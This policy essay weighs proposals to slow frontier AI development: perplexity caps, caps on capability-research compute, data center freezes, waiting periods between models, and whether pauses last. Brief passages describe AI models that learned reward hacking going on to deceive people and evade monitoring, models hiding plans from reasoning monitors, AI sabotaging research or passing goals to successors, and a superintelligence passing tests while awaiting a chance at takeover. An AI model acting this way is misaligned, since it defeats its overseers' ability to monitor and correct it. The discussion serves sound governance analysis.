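**Input limits** restrict the resources for AI development, such as chips, data centers or computing power. Developers naturally respond by getting more out of the inputs they still have. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that new laws in several countries assumed that AI improves through larger *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Companies were already turning to models that reason at length before answering. Efficiency gains have since made it harder to regulate training runs by size. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Anthropic trained most of the models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, far fewer than outsiders had assumed. A law that covered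 only larger runs would not have applied to those models.

Limits on inputs such as chips also give developers a stronger reason to drop precautions that reduce efficiency. For example, a company that cannot buy more chips has more to gain from switching to a more efficient design, even if people can no longer read the model's reasoning.

**Safety gates** let developers continue only when they meet a standard. The easiest way to pass may be to make a model look safe, for example by training it until the warning signs disappear. But a gate can also encourage safer designs. Lifland and colleagues would ideally have independent assessors estimate each company's risk and keep it below a limit, such as a 1% existential risk per month. Companies would then have a reason to agree on a design that was safer but ten times less efficient. But that limit still allows a risk of about 11% a year, and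 the system fails if the assessors are incompetent or the government abuses it.

**Speed limits** restrict how quickly AI may improve or how soon a company may use a new model. Developers can respond by saving up improvements for later or by advancing in ways that the official measure misses.

### What perplexity measures

OpenAI's November 2026 proposal combines a safety gate with a measure of progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that companies should compare their models by *perplexity*, which shows how well a pretrained model predicts unseen text.

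Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how perplexity is calculated. The calculation takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave each token before receiving it. The average of these logarithms is the *log-perplexity*, also called the pretraining loss. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the log-perplexity.

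Suppose a model gives the last three words of the sentence probabilities of 25%, 50% and 40%. The negative logarithms are 1.39, 0.69 and 0.92, which average 1.00. The perplexity is about 2.7, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely words. If a better model gives the same words 35%, 60% and 50%, the average falls to 0.75 and the perplexity to 2.1.

OpenAI's own models have improved by about that much. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on a test made from the company's unpublished code. At about 0.76, models began solving open mathematical problems. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

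That range may not be far away. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. At the new rate, a drop from 0.76 to 0.69 takes about five months instead of more than three years.

### OpenAI's proposed cap and its difficulties

Pachocki proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. David Manheim (2026) reports in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that OpenAI employees soon explained this was not yet a specific proposal.

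Pachocki names four difficulties:

- **Comparing companies.** Models split text into tokens differently. If one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a 25% chance, its log-perplexity on that word is 1.39. Another might split the word in two and give each half a 50% chance. Its prediction is equally good, but its average is only 0.69. Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so Manheim points out that an unadjusted cap would stop Anthropic sooner.
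- **Distance from practical tests.** A perplexity score does not tell a regulator whether a model can break into a bank. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score.
- **Progress outside pretraining.** Companies can improve a model greatly after the stage that perplexity measures.
- **An unknown floor.** Some of any text is unpredictable, and nobody knows how low the score can go.

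In the AI Futures Project's *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) assess a simple cap under which companies would train no model with a lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They think an outside body could easily make perplexity comparable across companies by testing every company's models on the same text. They also see two problems that make it hard to choose when to impose a cap, but think AI progress should slow down now anyway.

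They add that companies could cheat. A model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it would give Z zero probability. Auditors would notice that, but they might miss a subtler trick. Suppose a developer trained a model with a log-perplexity of 0.76 to give one common symbol a one-in-a-million chance wherever it appeared. If that symbol made up 1% of the test, the model's log-perplexity would rise to about 0.89, close to GPT-4's. To catch this, auditors would have to inspect the training data and try to bring out the hidden ability with further training.

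### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own figures, but objected that perplexity does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

Kaplan compared OpenAI's published scores with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, an overall measure of what a finished model can do.

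| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A log-perplexity cap at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same log-perplexity, but their capability scores are 130, 133 and 140.

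Kaplan mainly worries that companies under a cap would shift their effort to reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes his warning: "That may be a more dangerous path." Companies already have this alternative. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from work done after pretraining.

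How much a cap would still slow progress is uncertain. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released over 18 months. Among models with equally good pretraining, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open-weight models overall. If this pattern held under a cap, progress would continue at about half its normal speed, though the estimate ranges from 35% to 75%.

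The pattern may not hold for the leading closed models. A cap would also change how companies behave. They might put far more money into reinforcement learning and progress faster than Ivanov's figure implies, or find that more reinforcement learning adds little without better pretraining.

### Would more reinforcement learning make AI harder to oversee?

Reinforcement learning rewards results, and cheating is sometimes the easiest way to get them. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) that Anthropic uses thousands of training environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. In *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, the columnist 极客慢生活 (2026) cites a November 2025 Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring, even in situations unlike their training.

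Some people worried about this before anyone proposed a cap. In *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a forum post from late 2024, the author hoped that companies would build AI through language modeling alone. He or she accepted a little reinforcement learning to make models helpful, but not enough to increase their abilities dramatically.

Better pretraining can also weaken oversight. Pachocki expects current auditing methods to get worse as perplexity falls, and models to notice more often that people are testing them. A cap would postpone those problems. A model with weaker pretraining may also need to reason in written steps that a monitor can read, while a stronger one might solve a problem without writing anything down. So of two equally capable models, the one with less pretraining and more reinforcement learning could be easier to oversee.

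That advantage would disappear if the written steps stopped showing how the model reached its answer. A model rewarded for steps that look good to a monitor may learn to hide its real plan, and a company may give up written reasoning to save computing power. A cap is therefore safer if inspectors also check the training environments and companies keep the reasoning readable.

By slowing progress, the cap could still reduce risk even if Kaplan is right that the substitute, reinforcement learning, is more dangerous. If capability rose at 52% of its normal rate, each point gained through reinforcement learning would have to be almost twice as dangerous as an ordinary point before the cap increased the danger added each year.

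Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project reached a similar verdict. They think the perplexity cap would be good, though worse than other ways of pacing AI. The cap doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which they see as a reason to add more limits, unless the cap distracts people from better ones. But they doubt that the cap alone would last. Further training may already be enough to turn today's pretrained models into an AI researcher better than any human, which could then build smarter systems despite the cap.

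They would also want a neutral referee and limits on research into better pretraining. According to The Rupture Brief, OpenAI's essays do not name an outside verifier. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that companies could use the time under a cap to find better training methods. If they did, they would build up an overhang that rivals could steal.

### Capping the computing power for research

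The AI Futures Project would rather limit the research itself. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that each company record every job that runs on its chips, sort the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable, and publish the totals. An independent auditor would check them. The company would then keep capability research below a set share of its computing power and use the rest for other work, such as serving customers and safety research.

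In one of Larsen and Dean's illustrations, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capability research and 19% to serve customers. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use that year to prepare a more lasting agreement, such as Plan A.

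A limit set as a fixed share of a company's computing power restricts research less as that computing power grows. Reducing capability research from 64% to 15% of the total would cut its computing power by about three quarters. But if the total grew fourfold a year, capability research would be back to its original amount after about a year.

This plan would not push companies from pretraining to reinforcement learning, because both count toward the cap. It would give them a reason to describe capability research as something else, so Larsen and Dean count any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. They also count the computing power behind customers' conversations if the company later trains on them. However, this broad definition would also restrict safety research that happens to make models more useful.

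Lifland and colleagues had suggested a way to avoid this problem in August. Companies would use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research, and would publish the code and results of that research with few exceptions. Auditors would not need to decide what counts as safety, because a company would have little reason to pass off capability research as safety work if it had to give the results to its rivals. But anything useful for building stronger AI would also reach those rivals, including ones in countries that had not slowed down.

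Under either version, companies would look for methods that need fewer chips. They could also switch chips back to capability research quickly if the agreement ended, a danger that Larsen and colleagues acknowledge.

### Freezing data centers

The data center bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would limit computing power at an earlier stage. A company could still shift chips in its existing data centers from customers to researchers. But in Larsen and Dean's illustration, even a company that stopped serving customers altogether would gain only about 30% more computing power for capability research, and it would lose its revenue.

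The freeze would put more pressure on companies to improve their algorithms, which the bill does not restrict. It would also favor companies that already own large data centers over newcomers, which could further concentrate control of AI.

A freeze without the bill's export clause would mostly move construction abroad. The clause would make it hard to build in countries without similar protections, as long as those countries had no good substitute for American chips. Less AI would move abroad at first, but more of it might eventually run on chips that the United States could not control.

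### Making new models wait before they build the next

Dario Amodei wants to slow the use of AI to improve AI. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, called for slower growth in capabilities so that work on reducing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, proposed principles for AI legislation, including risk assessments, independent testing, outside evaluators inside companies, and a waiting period before a new frontier model may be used to help build the next one.

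Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own models. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lifland and colleagues had suggested a wait of perhaps nine months. They argue that it would also postpone when an AI could sabotage research or pass its own goals to its successor.

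A fixed wait matters more when AI improves faster. The table shows how far the best model a company could use for research would lag behind its newest model in ability if new models arrived continuously.

| Wait | Lag if ability doubles every year | Lag if ability doubles every three months |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3% | 10% |
| 60 days | 11% | 37% |
| 90 days | 16% | 50% |
| 9 months | 41% | 88% |

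Anthropic's wait would hardly affect research at the slower rate. Even at the faster rate, researchers could use a model 90% as capable as the newest. Amodei's legal wait would make a large difference during rapid self-improvement, when governments would most want a wait.

Developers could respond to a required waiting period by running more copies of an older model, or by using a rival's newly released model if the law covered only their own. They could also present a new model as a minor update, or stop training early so that the waiting period starts sooner. None of these would fully replace the newest model, but together they could shorten the effective wait considerably. During the wait, human researchers could also keep working and companies could train larger models.

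Anthropic's six-week delay has a similar weakness, because its researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the delayed training run will be about 13% more efficient. If effective compute normally grows 15-fold a year, that gain would make up about two and a half of the six weeks.

Outsiders cannot easily see which model a company uses for its research. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic published figures on how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. The company also plans to let independent evaluators see its internal systems. These steps would make it easier to check whether Anthropic kept to its own wait and whether it compensated by running older models more.

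Legal liability also matters, since lawmakers cannot foresee every substitute. Amodei wants companies that fail to take reasonable care to remain responsible for the harm they cause, even if they comply with the new law. Mowshowitz agrees but says liability alone does not give companies the right incentives.

### Which limits cover one another's gaps

The main proposals leave different kinds of work open.

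| Proposal | What is limited | What is left free | Likely substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity cap | How well pretrained models predict text | Reinforcement learning and research into better methods | More reinforcement learning on weaker pretrained models |
| 15% cap on capability research | The share of computing power spent on making AI more capable | Total computing power and service to customers | Methods that need fewer chips, and capability research under other names |
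| Data center moratorium with export clause | New US data centers, and hardware sales to countries without similar protections | Existing data centers and better algorithms | More efficient algorithms and foreign supply chains |
| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days | Use of the newest models for AI research | Older models, human research and larger training runs | More copies of older models, and new models presented as updates |

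The cap on capability research would restrict some of the work that the other limits allow. A company might respond to a perplexity cap by doing more reinforcement learning, or to a legally required wait by running more copies of an older model. Both responses would require computing power. Combining the limits would therefore leave companies fewer easy ways around them.

Kaplan instead wants companies to measure results, including perplexity, how capable their finished models are, how well those models can evade monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A company could not get around these measures just by switching to reinforcement learning, but it might still try to lower its scores, for example by postponing the last stage of training until after the test.

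More efficient algorithms are the hardest substitute to control, because a company can discover them in small experiments and use them on chips it already has. Larsen and colleagues would extend the perplexity cap to research on pretraining algorithms. Inspectors could find large experiments in a company's computing records, but would have much more trouble spotting a good idea a researcher tested on a few chips.

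## Whether a temporary limit can be ended, and what enforcing it does to politics

Most supporters of a pause describe it as temporary, but it could do lasting harm if nobody could agree to lift it, or if governments kept the powers they had used to enforce it. The two dangers are connected because a longer pause needs stricter enforcement, as more efficient algorithms make forbidden AI cheaper to build every year.

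### How a pause could become indefinite

Matthew Barnett argued during the 2023 debate on pausing AI that a pause might never end. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. Governments could ban it outright, as many have banned human cloning, or extend a pause meant to be short. They could also keep tightening safety rules until hardly anyone could comply. Barnett thought this kind of tightening had helped keep nuclear capacity in the United States almost flat since 1990.

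Barnett expected governments to extend a pause by default, because nobody could meet the standard of proof for ending it. Many people mainly fear an AI that hides its intentions even from experts who examine it closely. To prove a system safe, a company would have to show that the system was hiding nothing. He doubted that anyone could do this within decades without a breakthrough in *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a neural network.

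Ordinary testing would not be enough to show that a superintelligence is safe. To be 95% confident that a machine fails less than once in 100 uses, an engineer needs about 300 consecutive trials without a failure. Nobody can safely give a superintelligence 300 real chances to take over the world, and one that was waiting for a real chance would pass every simulated test.

Fear of overhang could also prolong a pause. If unused chips and methods kept piling up, officials would expect a larger jump in capability the longer they waited to end the pause, and might extend it again to avoid that jump. Raising the limit in steps would make ending the pause an easier decision.

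Bostrom describes another way a temporary limit could become permanent, one that does not require an overhang. People give far more weight to what is about to happen than to what will happen later, so a swimmer who has decided to enter cold water may balk at the edge. Officials who had set a date for launching superintelligence might likewise think "not today" when the day came, and again on every later date.

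Suppose a launch carries a 5% risk of catastrophe that further research cannot reduce, while other dangers add 1% for every year of waiting. Waiting then only adds risk. But if officials give dangers in the coming year twice the weight of later ones, launching now feels like a 10% risk, and launching next year feels like 7% (5% for the launch plus 2% for the year of waiting). They therefore wait, and face the same choice a year later. After 30 years, the other dangers would have created a 26% chance of catastrophe.

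Bostrom adds that the delay could continue even if every official were consistent. People in power who are neither old nor sick may prefer to wait a few decades, and their successors may feel the same. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay if several developers could launch. The danger is greater when a single developer dominates, or when an international body has broad discretion over the launch date, as it might under a strong treaty.

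How much the chance of permanence matters depends on how dangerous AI is. Suppose a pause would cut the risk of a failed launch from 20% to 10%, but might become permanent. For someone who considers a permanent ban an existential catastrophe, the pause is worthwhile only if the chance of permanence is below about 11%. If the pause would cut the risk from 50% to 25%, that threshold rises to about 33%. Barnett's estimate was for restrictions lasting more than ten extra years, and he did not find a permanent ban particularly plausible.

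### Fixing the conditions for resuming

Supporters of a pause usually reply that governments can decide in advance what would end it. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* accepts that AI development could become taboo. The campaign group proposes that development resume once provably safe AI is possible and there is broad technical and democratic consensus that people know how to build it. Its ban would cover only the largest general models, and authorities could still approve training runs they were confident were safe.

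These conditions specify when the pause should end, but they do not make it easier to end, because they require proof of safety, a standard Barnett thought could not be met. People who think nobody should build a superintelligence without such proof can accept that result, but for people who would tolerate a small remaining risk, the proposal may amount to a permanent ban.

Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for resuming development that do not require proof. Alignment researchers would need a record of solving problems over several years, and experts would have to agree that their methods work for superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to develop the technology. But the agreement forbids large training runs, so the researchers would have to build their record on fairly weak systems. World leaders might also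 demand progress on unemployment or concentrated power first, which would give opponents of resuming more reasons to refuse.

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued that a pause would be credible only with a defined trigger, agreed conditions for ending it and someone to settle disputes. The essay did not propose any of these. In *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, Hahn objects that a pause without conditions for resuming is "merely a deferral".

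If governments do nothing, a pause that lasts until officials certify that AI is safe will continue, while one with an expiry date will end. An expiry date keeps a pause from continuing just because officials put off a decision, but it could let development resume before the safety work is finished. It also doesn't guarantee that the pause will end, because governments can extend it. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

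Governments could also end a pause by accepting some remaining risk, as they do when they approve a new drug. If they set a maximum risk, as Lifland and colleagues suggest for pacing, nobody would have to prove that a system was perfectly safe.

### What happened to three earlier limits

Biologists imposed a moratorium on themselves in July 1974, when Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to postpone some experiments with *recombinant DNA*, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried, for example, about putting genes from tumor viruses into bacteria. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of this work could resume under safety rules that matched the danger of each experiment.

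The moratorium lasted about seven months. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued formal guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them as scientists gained experience. In 1982 the United States approved human insulin made by genetically modified bacteria. Berg wrote in 2008 that the technology had caused no documented harm to public health, although this does not show whether the moratorium prevented any.

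As with AI, the researchers themselves raised the alarm before any disaster. They also asked for a pause only on particular experiments and planned a meeting to decide what came next, which is much like agreeing in advance on how a limit will end. But biologists could use bacteria that survived poorly outside the laboratory, and could test whether they did. They didn't have to worry, as AI researchers do, that what they were testing might behave well only during tests. The biotechnology industry also hardly existed yet, so a seven-month delay did little harm.

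The second case took longer to end. In October 2014, after accidents at government laboratories, the United States stopped funding some *gain-of-function* research on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. Such research can make a virus more dangerous or contagious. The pause initially stopped 21 projects, but NIH later exempted 10.

A government advisory board finished its recommendations in May 2016, 19 months after the US pause in funding for gain-of-function research began. The government lifted the pause another 19 months later, in December 2017, and replaced it with a special review of risky projects. Officials can therefore end a pause without proof of complete safety, but half of this pause came after the advisers had finished. Nobody has measured how much the pause reduced the risk of a pandemic or how much useful knowledge it kept scientists from gaining. In May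 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a new pause in funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

Gain-of-function research resembles AI development because the same work can help both defenders and attackers, and because officials struggle to define which projects are dangerous. The US pause on funding it also left researchers with other sources of money free to continue, much as a national AI pause would leave foreign companies free. But the US government could stop many virologists by withholding grants, whereas frontier AI companies have private investors and far more to gain by continuing while others stop.

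Germany's nuclear phase-out is a good example of a short pause becoming permanent. In 2010 the government extended the lives of the country's reactors. Days after the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended the extension for three months and took the oldest reactors offline. Before the three months were over, the government decided to abandon nuclear power, and in June parliament voted to close every reactor by the end of 2022. The last three closed in April 2023, after a short extension during an energy crisis.

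The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated how German power plants would have operated without the nuclear closures that followed Fukushima. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, they found that coal power and net electricity imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. Their 2019 working paper estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year and put the total cost at about $12 billion a year. The version published in 2022 lowered the estimated cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths caused by pollution. They concluded that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the danger of a nuclear accident to think the benefits exceeded the costs.

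An AI pause could do harm similar to that of Germany's nuclear phase-out. Politicians may find it safer to keep the pause, because an AI disaster would be far more noticeable than deaths that a delayed technology would have prevented. But most of the deaths in Germany came from replacing working reactors with coal, whereas an AI pause that left existing models running would not take away a service people already had. Its harm would come from delaying future benefits and from other dangers during the wait.

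Merkel's pause also restored an earlier policy. Germany had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, and the movement against nuclear power was decades old. Other countries could still use nuclear power after Germany closed its reactors, but a global ban on superintelligence would leave no country to develop it.

Barnett also cites the moratorium on nuclear tests that began in 1958, because a treaty banning tests above ground followed in 1963. But the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, and more nuclear tests took place in 1962 than in any other year. The moratorium therefore also shows that a pause can collapse suddenly and the race can quickly resume.

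These cases show that temporary limits can end or become permanent, but there are too few to tell how often each happens. The two research pauses covered narrow kinds of work, and experts helped design the rules that replaced them. In Germany, a mass movement wanted to end the technology itself. The contrast fits Bostrom's view that an AI pause is more likely to become permanent if it grows out of a campaign against superintelligence as such.

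### Whether enforcement requires a police state

Barnett argued that keeping AI paused for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state. He compared a country that broke a pause agreement to a tax haven. Governments have a strong interest in stopping tax havens but have failed to, and a country that developed advanced AI alone could gain far more than a tax haven does.

Cheaper computing power would make enforcement harder. Barnett thought human-level AI might eventually be trained with about 10²⁴ operations, which cost roughly $1 million in 2023. Even if a ban on better hardware made chips about ten times as expensive, ordinary progress could bring the price back down within a decade. To stop algorithms from improving as well, governments would have to police research that people could do on ordinary computers and publish online.

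The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) likewise argues that an effective pause would involve "systematic surveillance and control of ICT [information and communications technology] capabilities worldwide". It doubts that countries would agree to this or could force a powerful state to comply. It also notes that the US government spent decades trying to keep strong encryption away from civilians, partly to protect its own ability to spy.

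Supporters of a ban point to existing arms control. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, cites treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as a partial precedent for checking compliance. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2025) carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities in 2024. In 2023 its inspectors spent over 14,000 days on site, according to Nuclear Engineering International. That is an average of about 38 inspectors on site each day, far fewer than a global police state would need.

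The nuclear system has also failed at times. North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The treaty let five countries keep their weapons, while a limit on superintelligence would have to bind the United States and China too. Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on uranium and plutonium, which have few everyday uses, but ordinary businesses use AI chips.

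Inspecting AI companies could also expose trade secrets. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing its secrets. AI companies might object for the same reason, since a stolen model or training method could help a rival catch up.

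Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would create some risk of authoritarian abuse, but they think the present path is more dangerous. They argue that if a company built an aligned superintelligence today, perhaps one to ten people would control it, with little public oversight. They would limit abuse of the enforcement system through narrow legal powers, shared international control and transparency.

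This is a strong reply to anyone who fears concentrated power but would accept a race to superintelligence. It is weaker if several companies would reach superintelligence at about the same time, or if governments would regulate it well without a pause. The proposed agreement would itself concentrate power, since the United States and China would initially run its governing council. Each could restrain the other, but they would share an interest in keeping other countries behind.

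Restrictions on research may threaten political freedom more than inspections of data centers do. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites the American "born secret" doctrine, under which information about nuclear weapon design is classified from the start, whoever produces it. In 1979 the government used this doctrine to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case after about six months, when similar information appeared elsewhere.

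Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research they want to restrict. Governments would interview these researchers and protect whistleblowers, so most citizens would not be monitored directly. But many of the researchers could also work on medicine or ordinary software, so officials would have to decide which ideas were too dangerous. Once AI could do the research, monitoring researchers would no longer be enough.

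### What inspectors would need now and later

Governments could begin inspecting large data centers quickly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says inspectors could count chips and install security cameras without new technology, if the host country let them in. Showing what the chips were doing would be harder. Inspectors might rerun part of a company's declared work in a data center that both sides trusted, but nobody has built one yet.

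Another option is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. Training a large model requires chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering users' questions requires much less. If a group of 128 chips had fast internal connections but only a slow link to the outside, it could still serve customers but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors could check the connections without reading the company's code.

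*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also considers physical inspection usable today, but notes that it takes a lot of labor and is not continuous. Cameras and automatic measurements would have to cover the time between visits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that most of the more technical methods would need years of research.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement into controlling known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They expect the first two to remain manageable. Inspectors can cut the power to a known facility as a last resort, and they can track new chips because only a few companies make the essential parts. Hidden chips are the weak point, since inspectors cannot monitor a facility they do not know about.

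The table uses their estimates of how hard it is to find a facility that nobody has tried to hide. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The last column assumes that a dangerous training run needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today and that this number falls by two-thirds every year, the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues use.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What could reveal it | Time until it is large enough |
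|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling equipment that is unusually large for the building | 2 years |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel | 4 years |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | Almost nothing visible from outside, since it fits in a 12-meter container | 6 years |

Inspectors could manage a search for data centers above 10 megawatts. A 2023 estimate put their number at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, though it probably missed some. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 megawatts would raise the number of known data centers to between 10,000 and 30,000, and millions of other commercial buildings use similar amounts of power. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four smaller ones.

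A government trying to hide a facility could do better. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the largest would be hard to hide. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Researchers could probably trace many of the rest, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million might remain unaccounted for. A cheating government could also split a training run among several smaller sites.

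The dates in the table depend on how fast algorithms improve. If dangerous training needed ten times fewer operations each year, a container of 100 H100-equivalents could run it after three years. If research restrictions slowed the annual improvement from threefold to about 1.7-fold, reaching that point would take almost 13 years. Better chips would also make hidden facilities smaller, because they deliver more computing power for the same electricity.

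This is why Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as chips. They expect that algorithms would otherwise improve until ordinary home computers became dangerous. They consider monitoring everyone who owns such a computer morally undesirable, even if it were possible, and would rather restrict a small group of researchers.

A pause of a year or two therefore requires much less surveillance than one lasting several decades. At first, inspectors could concentrate on big data centers and chipmakers. Later, governments would have to suppress research more effectively, search many more buildings, or let the pause end. A contributor to *Deconfusing Pauses* similarly argues that advancing technology would require ever more restrictive measures, and thinks a moratorium of years or decades could be very valuable, but only if governments eventually lift it.

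One reply to Barnett is that countries would probably abandon a pause before accepting a global police state. If so, a long pause is less likely to end in tyranny, but more likely to collapse at a time when even small groups could build dangerous AI.

### Institutions and values after a long delay

The best argument that a delay would improve institutions is that governments could decide who may control superintelligence before anyone has it. Once one company or country has an aligned superintelligence, it may have little reason to accept limits on its power. During a delay, nobody would yet know who stood to gain most, so it might be easier to agree on limits and on how to share the benefits. This could work even if people became no wiser during the delay, as long as they settled the rules in time.

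A delay makes such an agreement possible, but it does not force anyone to negotiate. Governments might spend the time arguing about the pause itself or building up their own AI programs for when it ends.

Barnett's main counterargument is that the distrust and corruption created by strict enforcement could outlast the pause. His example is East Germany, where communist rule still influences how people vote. The economists Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln estimated in 2007 that East Germans' views on the role of the state would take another 20 to 40 years to converge with those of West Germans. But East Germany was a dictatorship for about 40 years, so it is better evidence of what a global police state might do than of the effects of inspecting data centers.

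Barnett also questions whether people would still want the same future after a very long delay. Many arguments for caution assume that human values are fragile, so an AI that learned them slightly wrong could ruin the future. If values are that fragile, he argues, they could also get worse over thousands of years of cultural change. This is a serious objection to a pause that long, but it matters much less for one of five or ten years. Values can also improve, as when people turned against slavery.

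Hahn raises a more immediate problem. Policymakers and analysts already use AI to do research and weigh evidence, and if they rely on it too much, they may lose the judgment they need to govern stronger systems. Pausing work on new models would not prevent this, because people would keep using the old ones. But a pause could give schools and government agencies time to find ways of using AI that strengthen people's skills.

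History does not show that institutions generally get better or worse over a decade. The Cold War ended and many countries became democracies in the ten years after 1985, but the ten years after 1929 brought the Great Depression and the start of the Second World War. The state of the economy during a pause could therefore matter as much as the length of the pause. If a pause caused the recession that Bostrom fears, that recession would be a bad time to write rules for superintelligence.

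The argument that a delay would lead to better institutions is strongest when the delay lasts a few years, governments have specific laws to write, and inspectors watch only large facilities. It is weaker for an open-ended pause, because the officials who gained power from enforcing the pause might also decide when it was safe to end.

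## How these claims could be tested

Many of the estimates in this dispute are educated guesses, such as the chance that a pause would put a less careful company in the lead. No experiment could settle the whole dispute, because nobody can observe the same world both with and without a slowdown. If governments slow AI development and no catastrophe follows, supporters can credit the slowdown, while critics can say AI was never that dangerous. If a catastrophe follows, critics can blame the slowdown, while supporters can say it was too short.

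Researchers also cannot count AI catastrophes the way they count plane crashes, since humanity might not survive the first one. Years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence of safety. Suppose the risk is 1% a year under one theory and 5% under another. Five safe years have a 95% chance under the first theory and a 77% chance under the second, so after seeing them, someone who initially thought the theories equally likely should be only about 55% confident in the first.

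### Five quantities to estimate

The separate claims that the two sides rely on are easier to test. For five of them, the table gives an observation that would support one side and one that would support the other.

| Quantity | Would count for slowing | Would count against slowing |
|---|---|---|
| Time actually gained | New models fall behind the earlier trend on independent tests and stay behind. | Models return to the trend within months, because developers switch to methods the limit does not cover. |
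| Risk removed per year of delay | With an extra year, safety researchers find many more faults that others have hidden in test models, and their methods still work on stronger models. | The extra year makes little difference, or the methods fail on stronger models. |
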